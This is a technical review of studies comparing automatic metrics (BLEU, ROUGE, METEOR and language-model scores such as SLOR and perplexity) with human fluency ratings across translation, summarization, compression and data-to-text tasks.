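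Novikova and colleagues ran a much larger test on systems that turn structured data into a sentence. For example, one human reference for an input specifying a restaurant, its area and a moderate price range is "X is a moderately priced restaurant in X." They collected 2,460 outputs from three systems on three datasets about hotels and restaurants. Three crowdworkers rated each output on a six-point scale for informativeness, naturalness and "quality", which the instructions defined as grammatical correctness and fluency. The researchers took the median of the three ratings and computed its Spearman correlation with each of 21 metrics, separately for each system and dataset.

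The best word-based metric in each case had an absolute correlation of only 0.09 to 0.18 with human ratings of quality. Random numbers, included as a check, had correlations as high as 0.09. The strongest correlation with quality was 0.31, for the score that a grammar parser gave to one system's sentences without using a reference.

They also tested whether the metrics could predict which of two outputs for the same input had the higher quality rating, allowing for ties. On two of the three datasets, no metric did significantly better than chance.

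Two of their examples show how this happens. For a hotel with internet access, one system wrote "well there is a hotel with internet access called the donatello". The closest reference was "the donatello has internet". The median human rating was 6, the maximum, but the overlap metrics, rescaled to the same range of 1 to 6, averaged 1.4. Another output consisted of "i but" over and over. People rated it 1, and the overlap metrics averaged 1.1, only 0.3 lower than for the fluent sentence.

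Novikova and colleagues found that the metrics agreed better with people on bad outputs than on average or good ones. For informativeness, the correlations were 0.3 to 0.5 among low-rated outputs and barely reached 0.2 among the rest. But low ratings made up no more than 7% of the data, and 58% of the outputs had good ratings for quality, so the metrics agreed least with people on the most common kinds of output.

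Novikova and colleagues conclude that the metrics are reliable for system averages, but their averages support this only for informativeness, not for fluency. On one restaurant dataset, the system with more overlap had the lower quality rating, 4.54 against 4.77. On the other restaurant dataset, the system with more overlap was again rated slightly lower. On the hotel data, the two systems were rated almost the same, at 4.54 and 4.53. None of these differences was statistically significant.

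A year later, Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, got higher sentence-level figures on a similar task. The data came from the WebNLG Challenge, in which systems wrote text expressing one to five facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Shimorina sampled 223 inputs and took the outputs of nine systems. Crowdworkers rated each text for semantic adequacy, grammaticality and fluency on a three-point scale, with three judgments per text. The metrics were BLEU-4, METEOR (which also matches word stems and synonyms) and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference).

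At the sentence level, METEOR correlated with adequacy at 0.73. Every other correlation between a metric and a human criterion, including fluency, was moderate, between 0.49 and 0.59. Squaring these moderate correlations shows that the metric's ranking of the texts accounts for 24% to 35% of the variation in the human ranking.

At the system level, the only statistically significant correlation was between METEOR and adequacy, so a developer couldn't use these nine systems as evidence that BLEU tracks fluency. The result doesn't prove that BLEU fails to track fluency at that level, because a correlation across only nine systems has to be very strong to reach significance.

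The gap between 0.09–0.18 and 0.49–0.59 is large for two tasks that look so alike, and differences in study design probably explain much of it. Novikova and colleagues computed each correlation within a single system, where most outputs were good. Shimorina used texts from nine systems, and differences between strong and weak systems can raise a correlation even if the metric judges sentences from any one system poorly.

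### Where agreement is better

Espinosa and colleagues reported some of the highest sentence-level correlations with fluency ratings. They studied surface realization, the step that turns an abstract representation of a sentence into words. They collected 2,114 versions of 305 newspaper sentences from two realizers and a program that replaced nouns and verbs with synonyms. Two judges rated each version on five-point scales, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.63 for fluency, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). BLEU correlated with fluency at 0.62, and the best automatic result, 0.64, came from metrics of the TER family. The researchers also cite a 2007 translation study in which BLEU correlated at 0.722 with fluency and 0.690 with adequacy.

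The realizers started from the structure of the reference sentence, so most of the variation was in word order rather than vocabulary, and this helped the scores agree with the human ratings. Unlike NIST's judges, these judges could also see the reference while they rated fluency, and this may have pulled their ratings towards it.

"We need to clarify exactly what is wrong with it" had a fluency rating of 5 but a BLEU score of 0.56, because the reference had "what exactly" where it had "exactly what". Changing "what is" to "what's" left the fluency rating at 5 and lowered BLEU to 0.40. Agreement errors caused the opposite problem, because judges penalized them heavily while TERP, an extended version of TER, counted each one as a single wrong word. When Espinosa and colleagues compared whole systems, every metric correctly predicted more than half of the significant differences, but none predicted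 all of them.

The correlation was even higher for weather forecasts. Reiter and Belz's *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* compared BLEU, ROUGE and other scores with human judgments of computer-generated forecasts. Novikova and colleagues list a Pearson correlation of 0.96 from this study between the NIST variant of BLEU and the quality of the wording. That figure is system-level. Reiter and Belz did not correlate scores for individual texts because they thought BLEU-type metrics were not meant for single sentences. Forecasts also use a small vocabulary and a few stock phrases, so a fluent forecast can differ from its reference in fewer ways than a fluent news sentence can.

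These results fit the advice of Callison-Burch and colleagues, who considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad, incremental changes to one system, for comparing systems that use similar strategies, and, until a better metric came along, for tuning a system's parameters. They advised against using it to compare systems with very different strategies, to look for improvements in aspects of the output that BLEU models badly, or to monitor improvements that affect only a few sentences in the test set.

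An evaluator who cares about fluency often has one of the last two problems. Suppose a developer fixes a fault that drops the main verb from one sentence in fifty. Readers would notice the difference in every affected sentence, but the fix adds only one word to each and may not change BLEU measurably. Callison-Burch and colleagues suspected that researchers had already dropped good ideas for this reason. They proposed using human ratings to re-evaluate earlier attempts to add syntax or word-sense information to translation systems, which researchers had judged unsuccessful because BLEU did not rise.

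### What papers still report

The use of BLEU in translation papers is declining slowly. Yang and colleagues found it in 88.6% of them in 2020 and 61.8% in 2025. COMET, a trained metric, had reached 39% by 2025. Only 26% of the translation papers over the whole period included any human evaluation, so many had no fluency ratings to check the scores against.

Few papers state what quality BLEU or ROUGE is supposed to measure. Two annotators checked 50 randomly chosen papers for such a statement and found one for 12% of the mentions of BLEU and 11% of the mentions of ROUGE. The stated qualities also varied from paper to paper. For BLEU they included coherence, relevance and the retention of content, and for ROUGE they included relevance, the reuse of text, and grammar together with redundancy.

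Dialogue research is somewhat better placed to compare BLEU with human fluency ratings. Among dialogue papers with human evaluation, those that reported BLEU were about twice as likely as the others to have people rate fluency. The 133 papers that had both BLEU scores and fluency ratings could at least compare the two. In their checklist for evaluators, Yang and colleagues recommend naming the quality that each metric stands for and treating overlap scores as secondary in open-ended generation.

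Even papers that are sceptical of BLEU sometimes describe it as a measure of fluency. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to write peer reviews of scientific papers and compared the models' output with human reviews. They describe BLEU-4 as "sensitive to fluency at the clause level". On their test set, GPT-5.2 had a BLEU-4 of 0.0084, while Qwen3-30B, the much smaller open model they started training from, had 0.0177. If BLEU-4 reflected fluency, Qwen3-30B would be much more fluent than GPT-5.2.

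Both scores depend on very few matches. If they were computed over the whole test set with no brevity penalty, about 1 in 570 of the small model's 4-grams occurred in a human review, compared with about 1 in 2,500 of GPT-5.2's. Su and colleagues don't believe the ranking either. They attribute it to wording that happens to resemble the human reviewers', so they treat overlap scores as secondary indicators.

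## Why references fail when a system writes in its own words

Any system that writes in its own words risks getting a low overlap score, as GPT-5.2 did for its peer reviews. Sentence compression shows how this happens.

Toutanova, Brockett and colleagues (2016), in *A Dataset and Evaluation Metrics for Abstractive Compression of Sentences*, asked crowdworkers to shorten sentences. One source sentence is about the ways that "everyone in your household will benefit from your membership in Audubon", a bird conservation society. One worker wrote "Imagine how your household will benefit from your Audubon membership", and another wrote "Everyone in your household will benefit from membership in Audubon". Here are three invented outputs, with their BLEU scores against these two references (leaving out the full stops):

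| Output | Well-formed? | Matching words | Matching 4-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in your household will benefit from your membership | Yes | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 0.80 |
| Everyone in your household will benefit from your | No | 8 of 8 | 5 of 5 | 0.78 |
| Joining Audubon pays off for the whole family | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

A phrase copied from the source is usually well-formed, because a person wrote it. It is also likely to be in the references, because their writers started from the same sentence and kept much of it. Toutanova and colleagues aligned the human compressions with their sources and found that 75% of the words were copies and 17% were paraphrases. So when a system copies whole phrases, overlap and fluency tend to rise together, provided the system cuts in the right places. The output that breaks off at "your" shows what happens when it doesn't. The output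 about joining Audubon is fluent, but it gets no credit because neither worker used that wording.

### Counting the fluent versions

Suppose a sentence has six one-word slots, and any of four words would be fluent in each. The sentence then has 4⁶ = 4,096 fluent versions, and five references cover at most five of them, or 0.12%.

Overlap metrics also give credit for partial matches, so exact coverage makes the problem look worse than it is. If the system and the reference writers all choose at random among the fluent words, the chance that a given n-gram in the output matches at least one of k references is

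$$1-\left(1-4^{-n}\right)^{k}$$

| N-gram length | 1 reference | 5 references | 50 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 76% | almost 100% |
| 2 | 6% | 28% | 96% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 8% | 54% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 2% | 18% |

Every version is fluent by construction, so any difference between their scores comes from wording alone. Five references are enough to match most single words but hardly any 4-grams, and Papineni and colleagues associated the longer matches with fluency. A 4-gram would need about 180 references to have an even chance of matching.

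Real writers favour common wordings rather than choosing at random. This makes a match more likely, but the score then rewards the most predictable phrasing. Writers also change the structure of the sentence, which makes a match less likely, and Dreyer and Marcu's billions of translations show that real sentences have far more than 4,096 versions.

### Compressions by four systems

Toutanova and colleagues built their dataset from 6,169 source texts, each a single sentence or a two-sentence paragraph from news, letters, journals or non-fiction. Five workers shortened each text by at least a quarter. The researchers then removed the work of the weakest 10% of writers, which left 26,423 compressions. Three to five raters scored each compression for meaning and grammar. The grammar scale ran from 1 (major errors, disfluent) to 3 (fluent), so it was in effect a fluency scale.

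The researchers then ran four systems on 785 test texts and had people rate the outputs in the same way. Two systems, ILP and Seq2seq, could only delete words. The other two, T3 and NAMAS, could also use new ones. For each pair of systems, the researchers correlated the difference in metric scores on each text with the difference in human ratings. They did this for 80 overlap metrics, which varied in the units they matched, in their use of precision or recall, and in how they combined several references.

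The best correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for meaning but only 0.35 for grammar. ROUGE-L reached 0.49 for meaning and 0.27 for grammar. Noisy ratings probably don't explain the gap, because on the human compressions the raters agreed slightly better about grammar (a kappa of 0.38) than about meaning (0.31). The metrics looked much better when judged on each system's average score. Of the 80 metrics, 53 ranked the four systems in the same order as people did for meaning and grammar combined, but four systems are too few to rule out chance.

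Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, calculated the correlation with fluency separately for each system:

| System | How it shortens | Average fluency (1–3) | Correlation of ROUGE-L with fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILP | Deletes words | 2.22 | 0.47 |
| Seq2seq | Deletes words | 1.51 | 0.01 |
| NAMAS | Can use new words | 1.30 | 0.39 |
| T3 | Can use new words | 1.40 | 0.26 |

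Abstraction alone doesn't explain when ROUGE-L fails. ROUGE-L works best for ILP, which only deletes words, but fails completely for Seq2seq, which also only deletes. This is probably because Seq2seq often cut in the wrong places. Its words all come from the source, so many of them match the references whether or not what remains is a sentence, as with "benefit from your". SLOR, a score computed from a language model's probabilities, could still predict Seq2seq's fluency ratings to some extent, with a correlation of 0.26.

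Kann and colleagues point out that a correlation within one system is lower when its outputs are of similar quality. This could partly explain the lower correlation for Seq2seq, whose ratings had a variance of 0.17, compared with 0.35 for ILP. But the errors they report imply a variance of only about 0.12 for NAMAS, where ROUGE-L still reached a correlation of 0.39.

### Summaries of news articles

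Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, compared extractive and abstractive systems directly. They took summaries of 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset of news stories, by ten abstractive and three extractive systems. Five people rated each summary for fluency, which the researchers defined as the quality of individual sentences, and for three other qualities. The researchers calculated Pearson correlations between ROUGE and the ratings, and Kendall correlations between the rankings of the systems that each produced. These are the results for ROUGE-L and fluency:

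| Correlation | References | Abstractive systems | Extractive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Pearson | 10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Kendall | 10 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

The rankings agree better for extractive systems, as expected from the copying argument. But three systems is a very small sample, and the gap isn't specific to fluency. With one reference, the Kendall correlations of ROUGE-L with both relevance and factual consistency are also 0.49 for extractive systems and 0.29 for abstractive ones. The Pearson correlations are close to zero for both groups.

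Unreliable human ratings may have contributed to this. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers and three experts rate the same CNN/DailyMail summaries for *SummEval*, and the two groups' ratings were almost uncorrelated. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency, while the crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and marked it down for factual consistency instead.

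Fabbri and colleagues therefore used the expert ratings to test the metrics. They scored each summary against 11 references and ranked the systems by their average scores. The Kendall correlation with fluency was 0.61 for METEOR, 0.52 for ROUGE-1, 0.33 for BLEU and 0.26 for ROUGE-L. Summary length, which does not measure how well-formed the sentences are, also had a correlation of 0.26.

Measures of copying predicted fluency better than BLEU and ROUGE-L did, without using any references. The average length of the passages copied from the article correlated with fluency at 0.39, and the share of bigrams not found in the article correlated at −0.35. In these systems, summaries that copied more tended to have more fluent sentences, which improves the correlation with fluency of any metric that copying raises.

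Unlike Kryściński and colleagues, Fabbri and colleagues reported that most metrics had similar correlations for extractive and abstractive systems. They also noted that most of the neural systems weren't very abstractive, so the abstractive systems may have copied only slightly less than the extractive ones.

### References that people like less than the outputs

Scoring text by its overlap with a reference assumes that the reference is well written, but many references in summarization datasets are by-products of web publishing. The CNN/DailyMail references are bullet points from the news websites, joined into a paragraph. Some end with a prompt to click for more Manchester United news. In XSum, another common dataset, the reference is the sentence in bold at the top of a BBC article.

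Fabbri and colleagues' experts gave the CNN/DailyMail references an average of 4.79 for fluency. Ten of the 17 systems they rated scored higher, including a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article (4.94). The difference was larger for coherence, where the references averaged 3.26 and that baseline 4.16. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) got a similar result in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, where the CNN/DailyMail references averaged 3.20 for coherence and summaries by a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions averaged 4.15. Older systems trained on those references still got higher ROUGE-L scores than GPT-3.

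Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, asked people which of three summaries they preferred, without defining quality for them. The summaries came from GPT-3, from BRIO, a model trained on the dataset in question, and from T0, a model trained on many tasks. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best or joint best for 58% of 100 recent CNN articles, compared with 36% for BRIO. For 100 recent BBC articles, GPT-3 had 57%, followed by T0 with 30%.

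The researchers also calculated ROUGE on older articles from the standard test sets. On the CNN articles, GPT-3 had a ROUGE-L of 25 out of 100 and BRIO had 31. On XSum, GPT-3 had 21 and BRIO had 41. Researchers had usually treated a difference of 5 points or more as reliable evidence that people would prefer the higher-scoring system, but people in this study preferred GPT-3.

More paraphrasing does not fully explain GPT-3's lower ROUGE scores. On the CNN articles, GPT-3 used slightly more new bigrams than BRIO (41% against 36%). But on the BBC articles it copied more, with 42% new bigrams against 61% for BRIO and 67% for T0, and its ROUGE scores were furthest behind on XSum. The XSum references are highly abstractive, with 82% new bigrams, and BRIO and T0 had learned to write like them. T0 also beat GPT-3 on all three datasets it was trained on, but scored slightly lower on the fourth, *Newsroom*.

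An output can overlap little with a reference because the system reworded the source or because the reference writer did. Zhang and colleagues found that reference writers did this when they paid freelancers for better summaries. The freelancers copied runs of about 2 words on average from the source articles, while the GPT-3 model copied runs of about 12. People liked the two kinds of summary equally well. A metric that used the freelancers' summaries as references would give low scores to sentences the model had copied intact from professional journalists.

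These preference studies measured overall quality. Zhang and colleagues didn't collect fluency ratings because they found the models' output mostly fluent. The studies therefore show that overlap scores can rank systems wrongly, but they don't show how much those rankings would differ from rankings based on fluency alone.

### Abstraction or uniform fluency

When a system chooses its own wording, overlap with a reference becomes a weaker sign of fluency. The low correlations between overlap metrics and fluency ratings may also have another cause. If every system writes fluently, the ratings hardly differ, and even a good metric will correlate poorly with them.

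Uniform fluency can't explain the compression results. Three of the four systems averaged 1.5 or less on the three-point scale, and the best overlap metric still reached only 0.35. Uniform fluency is a serious problem in the news summaries, where 13 of the 17 systems that Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated had average fluency scores between 4.74 and 4.94. Much of the ranking therefore depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

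Kane, Kocyigit and colleagues (2020) found in *NUBIA* that BLEU scores agreed better with human ratings for bad translations than for good ones, as Novikova and colleagues had found for text generated from data. That fits the uniform-fluency explanation, although people rated overall translation quality, not just fluency. It also fits the wording explanation, because a bad translation rarely matches the reference by accident, while a good one can be worded in many ways.

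To separate the effect of abstraction from that of uniform fluency, researchers would need extractive and abstractive outputs with the same spread of fluency ratings, which none of these studies has. The closest comparison is between Seq2seq and NAMAS, whose ratings both varied little, and there ROUGE-L worked better for the abstractive system. The BBC results also show that a system can score low even when it copies from the source. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that overlap metrics fail when the system and the reference differ in wording for reasons unrelated to fluency, not that they fail on abstractive text in general. Abstraction is a common cause of such differences, and uniform fluency makes the failure harder to measure.

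### More references, or better ones

Collecting more references has given mixed results. On the compressions, using several references instead of one raised the best correlation with meaning from 0.49 to 0.59, which was statistically significant. For grammar, it rose from 0.29 to 0.35, which was not significant. Kryściński and colleagues were surprised to find that their correlations weakened with more references.

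A more promising idea is to change the style of the references. Freitag and colleagues suspected that translationese in the standard references lowered the scores of systems that write more naturally. They tested this on three English-to-German systems. The first was trained only on pairs of translated sentences. The second added automatic post-editing, in which another model rewrites the output to make it more natural. The third added back-translation, which creates extra training pairs by machine-translating ordinary German text into English. Earlier studies had found that back-translation makes output more fluent without raising BLEU much.

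Freitag and colleagues then had linguists paraphrase the standard references. In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed very little, so the final instructions were to paraphrase "as much as possible", using synonyms and different sentence structures.

| | Translated pairs only | With post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0–100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard reference | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
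| BLEU, paraphrased reference | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard reference, BLEU gave the highest score to the system that people rated lowest. With the paraphrased reference, it ranked the systems in the same order as people did, although the differences were only 0.2 points. Over the 22 systems in the 2019 WMT competition, a paraphrased reference raised the Kendall correlation between BLEU and human ratings from 0.72 to 0.79, and on the 2018 data from 0.75 to 0.91. Pooling all four references, two standard and two paraphrased, gave a correlation of only 0.75 on the 2019 data, because the standard references supplied most of the matches.

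This is good evidence that one well-chosen reference can be more useful than several similar ones, but the human ratings measured adequacy, not fluency. The matches also suggest that BLEU had become a better measure of content. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matching 4-grams included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the German for "7.5 magnitude earthquake" instead of stock phrases like ", he said." A system that gets these phrases right has conveyed the facts, but the rest of the sentence could still be badly written.

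Zhang and colleagues' results have the same limitation. When they replaced the XSum references with the freelancers' summaries, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human ratings changed from negative to clearly positive, but those ratings measured faithfulness to the article. For coherence, which is closer to fluency, they used only the original references. With those, the Kendall correlation was 0.48 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.71 on XSum, whose references people had rated as more coherent.

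### Training a system to raise its score

If overlap measured fluency, training a system to increase its overlap should make its writing more fluent. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus et al., 2017) tested this with three versions of a summarizer. The first was trained in the usual way, to predict each next word of the reference. The second was then trained further with reinforcement learning, with the ROUGE-L score of each complete summary it wrote as the reward. The third combined the two objectives. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles for readability, meaning how well written they were.

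| Training | ROUGE-L | Readability (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 35.5 | 6.76 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 39.1 | 4.18 |
| Both | 36.9 | 7.04 |

The version with the highest ROUGE-L was by far the least readable, and its summaries tended to end in fragments. One summary about the racing driver Jenson Button had the highest ROUGE-1 score of the three versions but ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." and a few isolated words.

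The formula for ROUGE-L shows why fragments can pay. With β = 1, it simplifies to 2·LCS/(m + n), where m is the length of the reference and n is the length of the output. Adding one word to the output increases n by 1 and, with some probability p, increases the LCS by 1. The expected score rises if

$$p>\frac{LCS}{m+n}=\frac{\text{ROUGE-L}}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a 20% chance of extending the match, even if it doesn't fit the words before it. Common words such as "in" and "and" often have that chance. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, and the model almost always wrote up to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) attributes the poor readability to the model losing what it had learned from next-word prediction.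 In support of this, the combined version kept that objective and was the most readable of the three.

Later systems used the ROUGE reward more selectively to limit the damage. Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, applied it only to the part of the system that selects sentences from the article, and a separate part rewrote them. Crowdworkers found the summaries more readable than those of an earlier system, the pointer-generator network. But Fabbri and colleagues' experts rated Chen and Bansal's system lower for fluency, at 4.50 against 4.79 for the pointer-generator. They gave their lowest fluency score, 3.65, to an extension of Paulus and colleagues' model that also rewarded new phrases, even though its ROUGE-L was higher than that of the baseline that copies the article's first three sentences.

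Work with much stronger models had a different outcome. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the only reward when training three language models to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-7B's average score over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a reward model trained on human preferences. A random reward gave 35.3, so the gain didn't come from the training procedure alone. Human evaluators rated the outputs of the BLEU-trained models about as highly as those of models trained with the reward model.

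Chang and colleagues had chosen BLEU after testing it on 889 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by language models, BLEU picked the answer people preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. Reference quality mattered a lot. A single reference from a strong model gave over 72%, while one from a very small model gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length.

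Chang and colleagues attribute BLEU's success to its sensitivity to correct facts and proper formatting. One of their example prompts asks for the world population in 2000 in two languages, and the better answer gets credit for the figure 6.1 and for having a heading for each language. The models also started from a much higher level than the 2017 summarizer. The weakest of the three, Llama-3.1-8B, needed ordinary training on example answers before BLEU could be used as a reward. The results show that optimizing BLEU need not ruin a strong model's writing, but without separate fluency ratings they cannot show whether the writing improved.

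## Scoring fluency with a language model's probabilities

An overlap metric rewards only wording that appears in a reference. A language model estimates how likely each word is to come next, so it can assign a probability to any wording. People write far more well-formed sentences than broken ones, so a model trained on their text should give a well-formed sentence a higher probability than a scramble of the same words. This score requires no reference or human ratings.

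### From probabilities to a score

The evaluator first chooses a model, preferably one that learned from text like the text under test. The model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sentence. Since the product is extremely small, it is easier to add up logarithms. For a sentence S with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, the log-probability under the model M is

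$$\ln p_M(S)=\sum_{i=1}^{|S|}\ln p_M(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

where |S| is the number of tokens. The result is negative, and it is closer to zero for a more expected sentence.

Log-probability alone is a poor fluency score. Every extra token adds another negative number, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones even when they are equally fluent. Rare words also lower the score. Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, point out that "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the second is much less probable. They also explain why no cut-off on raw probability can separate good sentences from bad ones. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more. Any other cut-off above zero also admits only a limited number of sentences, while a language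 has no limit on its number of good ones.

Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for length. The result is the average log-probability, and perplexity is the same quantity in another form:

$$\text{average log-probability}=\frac{\ln p_M(S)}{|S|},\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{-\ln p_M(S)/|S|}$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric mean probability of 1 in 10. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable to the model.

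Correcting for rare words requires each token's unigram probability, which is its share of all the tokens in a large corpus, whatever the context. The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR) subtracts the logarithms of these probabilities before dividing by length:

$$\text{SLOR}(S)=\frac{\ln p_M(S)-\sum_{t\in S}\ln p(t)}{|S|}$$

Kann and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the correction with "He is a citizen of France." and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu." The two are equally fluent, but "France" is usually more common in a model's training data. To use invented numbers, suppose each sentence has seven tokens, including the full stop, and the six shared tokens have log-probabilities that sum to −12 under the model and −35 as unigrams. "France" has a probability of 0.02 in this context and 0.0001 on its own, and "Tuvalu" has 0.0002 in context and 0.000001 on its own.

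| | France | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the sentence | −15.91 | −20.52 |
| Average log-probability | −2.27 | −2.93 |
| Perplexity | 9.7 | 18.7 |
| Sum of unigram log-probabilities | −44.21 | −48.82 |
| SLOR | 4.04 | 4.04 |

The sentence about Tuvalu has almost twice the perplexity of the other, but the same SLOR. The scores are equal because the context makes each country's name 200 times as likely as it is on its own. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) show in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that, in general, SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it, which measures how much the context raises or lowers the word's probability.

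Rearranging a sentence changes neither its length nor its unigram sum, so SLOR ranks different orders of the same words only by their probability under the model. If the model assigned "He is a citizen France of." a log-probability of −30, its SLOR would be 2.03. A probability score can therefore distinguish the shuffled sentences that BLEU could not.

The scores depend on how the first token is handled and how unigram probabilities are estimated. The first token has no context, so Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, gave one family of models a start-of-text marker. For another family, trained without one, they left the first token out of both sums and the length. Unigram probabilities should come from the model's own training data, which many developers keep private. Hu and colleagues instead estimated them from a million texts in FineWeb,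 a public web corpus. Tjuatja and colleagues estimated them for one family of models from 100,000 sequences generated by the largest model they tested from that family.

### Predicting acceptability ratings

Pauls and Klein proposed SLOR in 2012 for a different task. Lau and colleagues then tested whether it could predict how acceptable people find a sentence. To get sentences of varying quality, they took text from the British National Corpus and from Wikipedia in four languages, then machine-translated it into another language and back. Crowdworkers rated the results, and the researchers averaged 12 to 16 ratings for each sentence. They also used 133 examples that linguists had constructed to illustrate points of grammar. Each language model learned from about 100 million words of text, without any information about acceptability.

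The table gives Pearson correlations between people's average ratings and the scores from the recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it. The last column shows how well one randomly chosen person's rating of each sentence correlated with the average of the other people's ratings.

| Sentences | Log-probability | Average log-probability | SLOR | One person |
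|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Linguists' examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

On all five sets of translated sentences, SLOR did better than either simpler score, and on the Russian set it came close to the agreement between people. But it did badly on the linguists' examples, where even raw log-probability was better. People had no special difficulty with these examples, but the errors in them are probably more subtle than those of a translation program, and a network of that period may not have learned the rules they break. The translated sentences are the more relevant test for evaluating generated text because a machine made the mistakes.

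Lau and colleagues also tried scores based on only a few words in each sentence. They compared each word's log-probability with its unigram log-probability and scored the sentence by its third-worst word. On English Wikipedia this gave a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.57 for SLOR. The gain is small, but it suggests that averaging can hide a single bad word. If one misplaced word in a 20-token sentence lowers the sum by 6, SLOR falls by only 0.3, although a reader may think the word spoils the whole sentence.

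Later models did better. *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?* (2020) reports that the best model that used the words on both sides of each position predicted ratings as well as a simulated human rater did.

### From acceptability to generated text

Kann and colleagues applied SLOR to 2,955 shortened texts from the four compression systems that Toutanova and colleagues had tested. The texts had fluency ratings from 1 to 3. Kann and colleagues trained their own language models on English news, using whole words for WordSLOR and word pieces for WPSLOR. Using word pieces cut the vocabulary from 128,000 to 16,000 and the training time from about five days to 12 hours.

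| Score | References needed | Correlation with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| WordSLOR | 0 | 0.454 |
| WPSLOR | 0 | 0.437 |
| ROUGE-L | 3–5 | 0.429 |
| Average log-probability, word pieces | 0 | 0.413 |
| ROUGE-L | 1 | 0.406 |
| Average log-probability, words | 0 | 0.403 |
| Perplexity, word pieces | 0 | 0.344 |
| Perplexity, words | 0 | 0.325 |

SLOR's lead over ROUGE-L is very small. WordSLOR accounts for about 21% of the variation in the ratings, and ROUGE-L with several references accounts for 18%. Kann and colleagues report that the difference in correlation is significant but the difference in squared error is not. When they compared WPSLOR directly with ROUGE-L on 1,955 of the texts, its lead was not significant. SLOR's main advantage is therefore that it does about as well as ROUGE-L without three to five people having to write references for every input. The raters agreed only modestly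 with one another (a kappa of 0.337), which also limits how well any metric can match their ratings.

Perplexity correlated much less well with human ratings than average log-probability did, although each can be calculated from the other. The exponential in perplexity stretches the differences between bad sentences, so a few very unexpected ones dominate a Pearson correlation. Taking the logarithm of perplexity avoids this problem, as does using a rank correlation such as Spearman's, which would be the same for both scores apart from its sign.

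The correlations within each system bear on the argument that references fail because systems write in their own words:

| System | How it shortens | WordSLOR | WPSLOR | ROUGE-L, 3–5 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILP | Deletes words | 0.363 | 0.417 | 0.471 |
| Seq2seq | Deletes words | 0.257 | 0.201 | 0.013 |
| NAMAS | Can use new words | 0.340 | 0.312 | 0.392 |
| T3 | Can use new words | 0.343 | 0.360 | 0.256 |

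SLOR beats ROUGE-L on one extractive and one abstractive system, and its biggest win is on Seq2seq, so these results do not support a rule of using overlap for extractive systems and probabilities for abstractive ones. SLOR is more consistent, though, because WordSLOR's correlation stays between 0.26 and 0.36 while ROUGE-L's ranges from almost zero to 0.47. That consistency is useful because a developer cannot know in advance which of these systems a new one will resemble.

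The language models were trained on news, but WordSLOR correlated with fluency more strongly on non-fiction (0.484) and journal text (0.453) than on news (0.403). ROUGE-L did better than SLOR only on letters.

Kann and colleagues also combined the two approaches. ROUGE-LM rescales ROUGE-L and WPSLOR to the same average and spread and adds them. On the 1,955 test texts it reached 0.496, compared with 0.430 for ROUGE-L and 0.439 for WPSLOR. A regression model trained on 500 rated examples to combine the two scores, with another 500 for development, reached 0.594. Since the two scores are almost equally good predictors, adding them with equal weights is already close to the best weighted sum. Most of the further gain must therefore come from fitting curved relationships, for example if a low SLOR matters more when overlap is also low.

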